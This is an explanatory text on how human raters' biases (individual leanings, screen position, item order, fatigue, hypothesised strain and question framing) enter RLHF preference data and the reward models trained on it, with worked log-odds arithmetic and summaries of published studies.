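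A bias that affects only some raters enters the scores too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain at work may change what raters prefer. They have no new data to show that it does, but their formula applies to any cause. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters whose probability of choosing an answer has shifted by δ, the overall share moves from *p*₀ to *p*₀ + *f*δ, and the fitted difference changes by

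$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{p_0 + f\delta}{1 - p_0 - f\delta} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

If an error raises the chance of preferring one answer by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels, overall support for that answer rises by 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, support goes from 50% to 53% and the fitted reward difference changes by 0.12. If the answer already had 90% support, the same 3 points change the difference by 0.39, because log-odds change faster near the ends of the scale. Even the smaller change can matter if it recurs across a class of prompts, since later training can enlarge it.

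### Idiosyncratic bias and the number of raters

Suppose that each rater, like Marek, leans for or against answers that use the word "I", and that these leanings average zero across everyone a developer might hire, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. The reward model learns roughly the average leaning of the raters hired. For *m* equally active raters, that average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*m*, which is about 0.08 for 40 raters and 0.22 for five.

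More labels from the same five raters would not remove the 0.22, and a different five might produce a bias of similar size in the opposite direction. In the reward model, this leftover bias acts as a fixed bonus or penalty for the word "I", just as a shared bias would. With five raters, that bonus or penalty is typically more than half as large as the 0.4 bonus for confidence. Opposing leanings also shrink every gap, as random errors do, but only by about 5% with this spread.

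Raters' individual biases average out less when some raters label more than others. A team leaves the same typical bias as 1/Σ*w*² equally active raters, where *w* is each person's share of the labels. If Marek supplies 30% of the labels and 39 colleagues split the rest evenly, the team of 40 is equivalent to about 10 equally active raters, and the typical leftover bias doubles from 0.08 to 0.16.

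*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) reports such concentration in practice, with roughly 20 crowdworkers producing about 80% of the data. Even if those 20 had contributed equally and thousands of others had supplied the rest, the dataset would be equivalent to one with only about 31 equal contributors. Bai and colleagues evaluated their most prolific workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. That may have selected thoughtful people, but it would not have revealed a worker's dislike of the word "I".

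Raters may also be alike because they share a vendor or training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. By the same arithmetic as for correlated errors in an average, they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. If their leanings on "I" were correlated this strongly, the leftover would be 0.07 instead of 0.016. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation directly among preference raters. InstructGPT's results are somewhat reassuring, because a large leftover from individual quirks would probably have made its reward models much less accurate on raters they had not learned from.

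### Raters who apply different criteria

So far, each rater's bias has added a fixed amount to answers with a certain property. Raters can also differ in what they are looking for. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion she applies or a momentary lapse.

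They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model that is free to give every answer its own score. Under these conditions the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, the answer with the higher average win rate must get the higher score. (A small penalty on large scores, which keeps the fit finite, does not change the ranking.)

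An example from their proof shows how this can go against the majority. Ten raters judge three answers to a question about a dripping tap. Answer A is a full technical explanation, B is a short set of plain steps, and C suggests calling a plumber.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

Six of ten raters prefer A to B and six prefer A to C, so A's average win rate is 60%. B loses to A but beats C by nine to one, so it averages 65%. C averages 25%. The fitted scores are 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, and the reward model predicts that 54% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. B comes first because nobody ranks it last. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, the six raters who prefer A also value it very highly, so A has the highest average value as well as a majority over each rival,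 but it still comes second.

The result changes if the developer stores only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting the model to majority labels ranks answers by the number of pairwise contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first. The ten raters made no mistake in either case, and which answer ranks first depends on how the developer pools their choices.

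It also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose the language model writes two more versions of B that differ only in wording, so raters choose among the three at random. B's average win rate falls to 57.5%, because half of its contests are now against near-copies, which it beats only 50% of the time. A still wins 60% of its contests and moves into first place, although no rater has changed their mind about the tap. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which often express the same answer in many forms.

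Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with hidden context, the fitted model ranks answers by average value if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary random error can meet this condition. The ranking can be distorted when some answers divide raters more than others, as the technical explanation does.

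No fitting method can fully solve the problem, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. If an answer is better than its rival by 3 points for half the raters and worse by 1 point for the other half, it is better by 1 point on average. If it is instead better by 1 point for half and worse by 3 for the rest, it is worse by 1 point on average, but the dataset records an even split in both cases. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that, with one comparison per rater, indifferent people look the same as two equal camps with strong opposing preferences.

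Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixed criteria on Anthropic's public preference data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that a reward model could no longer predict the criterion from the prompt. They then collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training). A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%. The model trained on both fell in between, at 25.1%. GPT-3.5's labels matched the original human labels only 63% of the time when it applied the same criterion, so the experiment is better evidence that criteria get mixed than of how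 much they would mix among human raters.

### Decisive scores for divided raters

A fitted difference of 0.41 means that 60% of choices favor one answer. Every rater may mildly prefer that answer and choose it six times in ten, or six raters in ten may always choose it while the other four never do. A Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores in both cases.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how often real raters are divided and why. It used the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been released with only pooled labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The paper counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was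 true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

They drew up a list of causes from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. They could assign several causes to a pair, and their classifications agreed only moderately.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
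| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, another 20% involved a choice between two ways of refusing a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error. However, their sample excluded pairs on which raters agreed, so it provides little evidence about how common shared mistakes are.

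Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and measured how strongly each model favored the answer it scored higher. With majority labels from MultiPref, the average predicted probability for that answer was 0.786 on pairs where raters agreed, 0.798 on divided pairs, and 0.663 on pairs that most raters called a tie. The model therefore favored one answer less strongly when raters saw little difference between the two, but not when they saw a large difference and disagreed about which was better.

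Keeping the minority's choices, which majority labels discard, did not help the model separate agreed pairs from divided ones. Training on every individual label made it less confident overall, with average predictions of 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for divided ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried using small score differences to identify divided pairs, but this did slightly worse than guessing in both datasets. The test sets were small, however, with 127 agreed and 178 divided pairs in MultiPref, and in HelpSteer2 the average prediction with majority labels was somewhat lower for divided pairs (0.722) than for agreed ones (0.751).

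In principle, a model that fitted every label perfectly would give similar rewards to two answers that divide raters. These models did not, probably because they pool choices across pairs through shared features. If most raters prefer longer answers and a minority strongly prefers shorter ones, the model learns a positive weight on length and applies it even to pairs on which raters would split evenly.

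## Screen position, sequence and the state of the rater

When Joan compares the two Everest answers, her choice may depend on which answer is on the left, which pairs she judged just before, and how long she has been working. Software can randomize which side each answer appears on and the order of the pairs, which removes most of the harm from position and sequence. Randomizing doesn't keep Joan from getting tired, so changes in her condition can still bias the dataset.

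### Where an answer sits on the screen

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a classic demonstration of a position effect. They ran two studies in shops under the guise of a consumer survey, asking passersby which of four garments was of the best quality and why. One study used four different nightgowns and 378 people, and the other used four identical pairs of nylon stockings and 52 people. In both, people chose the garment on the far right disproportionately often. With the stockings, they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after trying unsuccessfully to vary the garments' smell.

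Because the stockings were identical, the four-to-one preference was entirely error. It equals 1.39 in log-odds, well above the 0.8 assumed for screen position in the previous section. If a position bias of 1.39 acted on two answers with a true difference of 0.5, random order would keep the better answer ahead but reduce the fitted difference to 0.32. The bias in raters is probably smaller, because the answers they compare differ.

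Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have kept a shopper's habit of holding off on choosing the first garments they see. If so, the effect depends on the order in which people look at the items, and raters who read from left to right might also favour the second answer.

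Many researchers have taken the stockings study as evidence that people can't introspect reliably on their decisions. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes this, arguing that introspection is about the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process. This argument isn't evidence against the position effect. It also gives developers no reason to rely on raters' explanations, because a position effect is one of those causes.

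*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models using 17,676 votes on which of two role-play replies showed more social intelligence, for example in a tense reunion between former colleagues. Raters had to justify every preference in writing, which was one of the study's safeguards. Option B still won 43.6% of the votes and option A 39.2%, while the rest were for both replies being good or both being poor. Among votes for one side, B's share was 52.7%, or 0.11 in log-odds. With so many votes, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

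Wang and colleagues call this a mild position effect. If the order is balanced, an effect of 0.11 would reduce a true difference of 0.5 by less than 0.002. The effect matters more in a majority vote on evenly matched replies. If three raters vote independently and none calls a tie, B wins 54.0% of the majority votes, and its lead over A grows from 5.3 to 8.0 percentage points.

The lean shows a position effect only if each model appeared as A and as B equally often. If stronger models filled slot B more often, B would win more votes even if raters ignored position. *PerSo* (2026), which had people and language models choose between two persuaders, had this problem. The correct answer came second in most of the cases its human raters saw, so their preference for the second option partly reflected good judgment.

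Length had even less effect in *Social Arena*. The winning reply was the longer one in 51.05% of comparisons, and the median difference was three tokens (words or pieces of words). But role-play replies are short and differed little in length, so the result may not apply to datasets with longer answers.

The shuffling must also happen before the rater sees the pair. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) merged three existing human preference datasets and randomly labeled the responses in each pair A and B. This suited the paper's purpose of comparing people's preferences with those of language models. But after such relabeling, people appear to choose A about half the time, regardless of which screen position they favored. Any position effect remains in their choices but can no longer be detected from the new labels.

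### Which answers share the screen

Screen position had very little effect on how professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). The translators saw one to four versions side by side in shuffled order and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers thought the first version might get closer scrutiny, but scores were distributed almost identically in every position. The translators marked individual errors before scoring and could return to earlier screens, which may have protected them from habits that affect quick judgments.

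The quality of neighboring translations had a small effect on a translation's score. The same translation appeared on several screens with different neighbors, so Zouhar and colleagues could compare its scores beside stronger and weaker translations. A stronger competitor lowered the score by about 0.5 points on average. Estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on how many translations shared the screen and how the researchers measured the competition.

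A half-point bias is tiny beside the random and individual differences between raters. When translators saw three versions at a time, two of them scoring the same translation differed by 17 points on average. If their errors follow a bell curve, the error in a single score has a standard deviation of about 15 points, and reducing that to half a point would require averaging about 900 independent scores. Translators who saw one version at a time differed by 20 points, so showing three together also made scores more consistent. For most purposes, that gain outweighs the bias.

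Choosing the neighbors at random nearly cancels the effect, because every translation system then has neighbors of similar average quality. A slight imbalance remains because the best system is never its own neighbor, so its neighbors are weaker on average than those of the worst system. This widens the gaps between systems a little but doesn't change their order.

When a rater chooses between two answers, a contrast that makes the weaker one look worse would not change the winner, though it might lead the rater to report a larger margin. A third answer could do more harm by making one of the other two look better. When developers split a longer ranking into pairs, as they did for InstructGPT, the Bradley–Terry model treats each pair as if the rater had seen only those two answers, and the stored pair would not record the third answer's influence. Zouhar and colleagues note that earlier translation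 studies observed influences of this kind, sometimes called the decoy effect.

### Why position effects are harder to measure in people

A researcher can test a language model for a position effect by swapping two answers and asking again. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FiRE* with seven language models that compared English-to-Chinese translations for faithfulness, fluency and style. On average, more than 30% of the judgments changed after the swap.

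Gao and colleagues did not repeat the test with their human raters, because people may remember a pair they have seen. A rater who recalls her first verdict may repeat it to be consistent, which would hide a position effect. She may also change her choice because of something she learned on the first reading, such as where the mistake is. A language model that receives the swapped pair without the earlier exchange has no memory of the first reading.

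Even a language model may change its judgment when the order of two translations is swapped without preferring one position overall. When judging style, QwQ-32B changed its judgment in 23.5% of pairs, yet it chose the first translation 50.8% of the time across both orders. Its changes may be mostly random, or its position effects may run in different directions on different pairs. GPT-4o changed its judgment in 48.5% of pairs and clearly favored the first translation, choosing it 70% of the time. A swap test on people would therefore need a control group that sees the pairs again in the original order, to show how often raters change their minds anyway.

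Researchers can avoid the memory problem by showing each order to a different group of people, but this measures only the average effect of position. If half the raters favor the left and half favor the right, the two groups will make similar choices even though position affects every rater.

### What the rater judged just before

Raters usually judge many items in a row, and one item can affect how they see the next. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. In a contrast effect, the new item seems less like the previous one, just as people look shorter after you see someone very tall. In an assimilation effect, the new item seems more like the previous one, as when an unethical politician makes other politicians seem less ethical.

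*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such contrast effects may explain part of the disagreement between annotators. One person's impression is weak evidence, but the paper cites earlier studies that found sequence effects in ratings of emotional intensity and in product reviews.

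*MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) likewise assumes that recently heard clips influence people who rate emotional speech. It compares ratings of clips heard in random order and in context to find which are closer to the speakers' own reports. Shuffling the clips removes context that could help a rater recognize the emotion.

Carry-over from preceding items averages out across raters, like other random errors, if each rater gets a separate random order, but not if they all share one. Joan may distrust the confident Everest answer after reading three confident answers that were obviously wrong, while Marek may find the same tone refreshing after reading three timid ones. If the preceding items typically shift a score by 5 points, the average of 15 raters is typically off by 1.3 points with separate random orders, but by the full 5 points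 if all 15 see the same order. Over many items, a shared random order still favors no particular kind of answer.

Beck and colleagues studied a slower change, over a whole batch. They analyzed 44,550 annotations by 908 people in the United States, who each judged whether 50 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Both labels became less likely later in the batch, and the 50th tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hateful and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. The study compared five screen layouts. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and label, and none showed an increase.

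All 15 raters of a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so averaging their labels does not correct for the 50th tweet's lower chance of being labeled hate speech. If each rater had seen the tweets in a different order, every tweet's hate speech rate would have been about 1.4 points lower than in first place, and comparisons between tweets would have been fair. The overall rate of hate speech labels would still depend on the length of the batch. The labels don't show whether the early or the late judgments were more accurate.

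The shared order also made it impossible to separate the effects of contrast, learning and fatigue. Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may be the main cause, because the differences between layouts did not match what contrast or assimilation would predict. They also acknowledge that the randomization may have failed to balance the tweets.

A rater's growing tolerance of offensive language might cancel out within a pair if both answers are equally offensive. But if only one is offensive, the offense counts for less late in the session. Random order gives every kind of pair the same mixture of early and late judgments, so the reward model learns an average penalty for offensive language. If the developer always puts safety prompts last, the model learns a smaller penalty. A similar problem can arise in active learning, where a program chooses whichever item would help the model most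 as the next one to rate, so an item's place in the queue may depend on its content.

### Tired raters

A tired rater may guess or fall back on a shortcut. Guesses add only random error, but a shortcut that many tired raters use, such as trusting the more confident answer, adds to a shared bias.

Suppose 75% of rested raters choose the correct Everest answer, but only 40% of tired raters do, because they judge by tone and favor the more confident answer. If a third of all judgments come from tired raters and the order is random, the correct answer gets 63% of the choices. If the Everest pair always comes last, when everyone is tired, the correct answer gets 40% and loses. Random order prevents that loss, but tired raters' preference for confidence then affects every pair in which the answers differ in tone.

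The evidence that labeling quality declines with fatigue is mixed. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of texts and measured the length of runs of identical labels. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, which means the chance that a label repeated the one before it rose from about 31% to about 44%. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply, which fits the paper's explanation that annotators had begun labeling automatically. But only two of the three showed a consistent rise, and a batch in which most texts express the same sentiment would also produce longer runs.

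*Cascading Biases* (2022) found almost no such decline among crowdworkers who wrote questions about short passages. It correlated the number of examples a worker had already completed with five signs of taking shortcuts, including spending little time and copying from the passage. The average correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. Practice may have offset fatigue, and the averages could hide opposite trends in different workers.

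Neither study had people compare two answers from a language model. Preference raters must read both answers and often check their claims, so fatigue might affect them more than it affects people labeling short texts. A direct test would place pairs in which the better answer is known at random points in a session and track how accurately raters choose over time.

### The hypothesis of shared strain

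Raters may also be under strain for reasons other than long hours. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the preferences of raters who work under the same distressing conditions could shift in the same direction. They propose an audit, but this is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain in data work comes from content moderation and safety labeling rather than preference rating.

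Strain on raters could affect preference labels in two ways. Workers may move between safety labeling and preference rating for the same vendor and carry distress from one job to the other. Preference rating can itself be distressing when prompts concern abuse, self-harm or violence. Strained raters might favor answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and take longer to suggest practical help.

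Independent ups and downs in raters' moods would tend to average out, but a persistent shift in one direction would not. Correlation between raters does not change the average size of such a shift, but it makes that size harder to estimate.

Shuffling the prompts would spread distressing material evenly among raters and keep neutral prompts from always following disturbing ones. All the raters would still be exposed to distressing material, so the average effect of strain on the labels would remain.

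Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, which need different kinds of data.

| Prediction | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content grows | Raters' choices and work histories, which are proprietary |
| A model's validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions | One model's answers to different kinds of prompts |
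| Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Answers from models with known differences in rating conditions |
| On distress prompts, affected models validate feelings more and redirect users to coping strategies or help less | Answers from models with known differences in rating conditions |
| On ambiguous safety prompts, affected models offer support more often than a formulaic refusal | Answers from models with known differences in rating conditions |

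Only the first prediction concerns raters directly. The others concern the finished model, whose style can have many causes, including deliberate design and instructions added after training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast their hypothesis with a general push towards warmth, which they assume would affect all prompts about equally. That alternative is easy to rule out. Even rested raters might want a warmer answer for a grieving user than for someone asking about the boiling point of water, so the second prediction could come true without any strain on the raters.

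The proposed audit would use 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases, with at least five answers per prompt from each model. It would measure features such as the ratio of validating to redirecting sentences and how early the first validation appears. A planned pilot would apply these measures to three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu 3, so the pilot can test whether the measures work but not whether strain affected human raters.

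Developers usually check a reward model by comparing its predictions with choices left out of training. This check would miss errors caused by strain if the same strained workforce made those choices. Timestamps and rater identities, where they exist, could provide better evidence. A developer could use them to look for changes in preference after a run of disturbing prompts or over a long session. The hypothesis that strain changes preferences would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time, or if changes in topic, model version or instructions explained any drift.

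Showing that strain was the cause would require a controlled experiment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral conditions with raters under induced stress. This would require ethical review because inducing stress could retraumatize participants. Randomly assigning raters to the two conditions would let researchers measure the effect of stress but would not cancel it.

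## Wording, framing and the form of the answer

Shuffling works for screen position and item order because the software can easily produce the alternatives, but the question usually has only one version. Every rater reads the same instructions, question and permitted answers, so any influence these have extends to the whole dataset.

### Two classic experiments

The standard demonstration of a framing effect is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 400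 people dying under the first, and a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would under the second. Only 22% chose the certain option.

In log-odds, support for the certain option fell from 0.94 to −1.27, although the two descriptions mean exactly the same thing. That shift of 2.21 is larger than the 1.39 position effect in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic kept the wording the same and changed the form of the answer. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. One bet in each pair gave a high chance of a small win, and the other a low chance of a large one. People first chose the bet they would rather play and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. Of 173 participants, 127 asked a higher price for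 the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing a bet draws attention to the chance of winning.

Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, because people form them when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. On this view, there is no true preference for the price or the choice to distort, so a developer needs some outside standard to treat either one as the error.

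### Why a shared frame does not average out

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, compare raters with survey interviewers. Each interviewer pushes people's answers slightly in one direction, for example through tone of voice. Like raters' idiosyncratic biases, these effects cancel when a survey employs many interviewers. Bias from the questionnaire's wording does not cancel, because every interviewer reads out the same words.

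When every rater sees the same question, their individual reactions to its wording average out. But if the wording pushes most of them the same way, averaging does not remove that shared bias.

A majority vote can enlarge this bias. If juries of 11 people decided Tversky and Kahneman's problem by simple majority, 94% of the juries that read about lives saved would choose the certain option, compared with 2% of those that read about deaths. The difference between the two wordings would grow from 50 percentage points among individuals to 92 among juries.

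Showing each wording to half the raters would bring support for the certain option to 47%, but there is no particular reason to treat that figure as correct. Two answers can appear in only two left-to-right orders, so averaging over both treats the positions equally. A question has countless possible wordings, however, and a third wording might produce 60%. Counterbalancing offsets only the differences between the wordings a developer includes.

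The most widely shared frame in preference datasets may be the question of which answer is better. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) contrasts this with asking which is worse, and cites a finding about two vacation spots, one with more good features and also more bad ones. People asked which spot they would prefer tended to pick that one for its good features, and people asked which they would cancel tended to pick it for its bad ones. The paper suggests that always asking for the better answer may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful answers. It measures reward models rather than raters, so this remains a hypothesis about how people judge.

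*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested different wordings of the question put to people comparing examples of behavior. One wording steered them towards adding up the rewards already collected, another towards judging how far the behavior fell short of the best available decisions, and a control favored neither standard. Rewording alone moved people's preferences towards the intended standard. Developers can therefore use wording to steer raters towards a chosen criterion, but careless wording can also steer them towards an unintended one.

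### One labeling task in several versions

The best experimental evidence on how task design affects labels comes from hate speech labeling. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, varied the structure of a task in which people labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. According to the conference slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, 1,007 people each labeled 20 tweets. Some chose one of the three categories on a single screen. Others answered a yes-or-no question and, depending on their answer, a second one. The table pairs these layouts with the label rates that Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) report in *Annotation Sensitivity*. The last column gives the remaining share, which includes a few "don't know" answers.

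| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three categories | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first, offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first, hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The 33.8% in the bottom row must exclude hateful tweets, because raters saw the hate speech question only after calling a tweet offensive. Counting those, they called about 73% of tweets offensive. Kern and colleagues describe the two orders as having opposite effects, but comparing the raw rates is misleading because the questions were conditional.

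Compared with the single-question layout, both alternatives produced more of the answers that ended the task early. Hate speech labels rose by 5.3 points when a "yes" to hate speech ended the task for that tweet, and "neither" labels rose by 8.2 points when a "no" to offensive language ended it. Survey researchers have found that some respondents give false answers to avoid follow-up questions, which they call motivated misreporting. The rise in hate speech labels could also come from raters who see only the hate speech question and don't realize that a milder category comes next.

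In their own experiment, Kern and colleagues asked everyone both questions. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned them to five versions of the task. All five versions used the same 3,000 tweets, definitions and examples, and each had three raters per tweet. Beck and colleagues later used the same data to find that labels become rarer towards the end of a batch.

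| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

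Raters applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect most developers use this layout because it takes the fewest clicks. They offer several possible explanations for the result, but cannot tell from their data which is right. Raters may have ticked one label and moved on, even when both applied. The order of the buttons may have mattered, since the hate speech button always came first. Seeing the two categories together may also have made raters focus on the differences between them.

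When the two questions about each tweet appeared on separate screens, putting the hate speech question first raised the rate of hate speech labels by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 points in the earlier experiment. The two studies used different tweets, but the smaller gap is consistent with skipped questions explaining part of the earlier effect. When raters went through the whole batch twice, once for each question, the rate of offensive language labels was 4.6 points lower if that question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters were tired or bored by then.

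### What trained models learn from each version

Kern and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labels from each version, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. They tested the classifiers on labels from all five versions combined. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. No version was best overall, but the one-screen version gave the worst classifier for offensive language.

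These accuracy differences are small, but the classifiers' predictions show more clearly which disagreements training removed. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Versions compared | Agreement between majority labels | Agreement between classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, among the four versions with separate questions | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |
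| Offensive language, one screen against each of the other four | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |
| Hate speech, all five versions | 0.48–0.60 | 0.75–0.84 |

A majority vote of three raters contains much random error, so even two equivalent versions would disagree on many tweets. Fitting one classifier to thousands of labels averages out much of that error, and the classifiers for the four versions with separate questions agree closely. The one-screen classifier still differs from them, and by a wider margin than its labels did, as we would expect if the layout shifted raters' judgments in a consistent way that the classifier could learn. Some of the added agreement comes from the classifiers' common starting point. A classifier of single tweets is also simpler than a reward model, but both pool across examples in the same way.

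A developer with only one version of the task would not see these differences. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same human labels and measured how much the overall rates varied across the five versions. The standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Including this variation makes the variance of an estimated rate 13 to 15 times as large as the sampling variance alone. Therefore, 3,000 tweets labeled under one arbitrarily chosen design estimate how common such tweets are only about as precisely as 200 to 230 tweets would if design made no difference. Labeling more tweets under the same design would reduce only the sampling error.

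A developer also can't find the effect by testing the designs on a language model instead of on people. Reiter and colleagues gave the tweets to seven models under 12 task designs. Asking for both labels together lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' rate by 2.7.

### The same rater and the same content

Kern and colleagues compared groups of raters, while Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency within individuals. Their first source was PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers out of 100. Some people happened to score the same or closely similar content more than once. Among 683 pairs of closely similar items scored by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 44 of those 136 pairs involved exactly the same prompt, answer and chatbot, so the 20%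 rate is not a pure measure of how often people contradict themselves.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 exact repeats by hand. The scores differed by 35 points on average.

| Interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
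| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The scores are recorded data, to which the researchers added their own interpretations. They looked only at contradictions, so the table cannot show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. A low score for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might also have a more ordinary explanation, since PRISM participants scored several chatbots' opening replies side by side and someone may have found a competing greeting warmer.

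Ghafouri and colleagues studied wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for a chatbot to comply with various prompts. They identified three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise reactor power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

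For pooling, the average scores matter more than the individual swings.

| Equivalent prompts | Average for first wording | Average for second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the app and reactor prompts. On the app prompts, upward and downward changes nearly cancelled out, and the averages differ by only 1.1 points. On the reactor prompts, most of the changes went in the same direction, leaving a gap of 14.9 points that a larger crowd would not close. Inconsistency within individuals is therefore a poor predictor of whether a wording effect will survive pooling, which depends on whether the changes share a direction.

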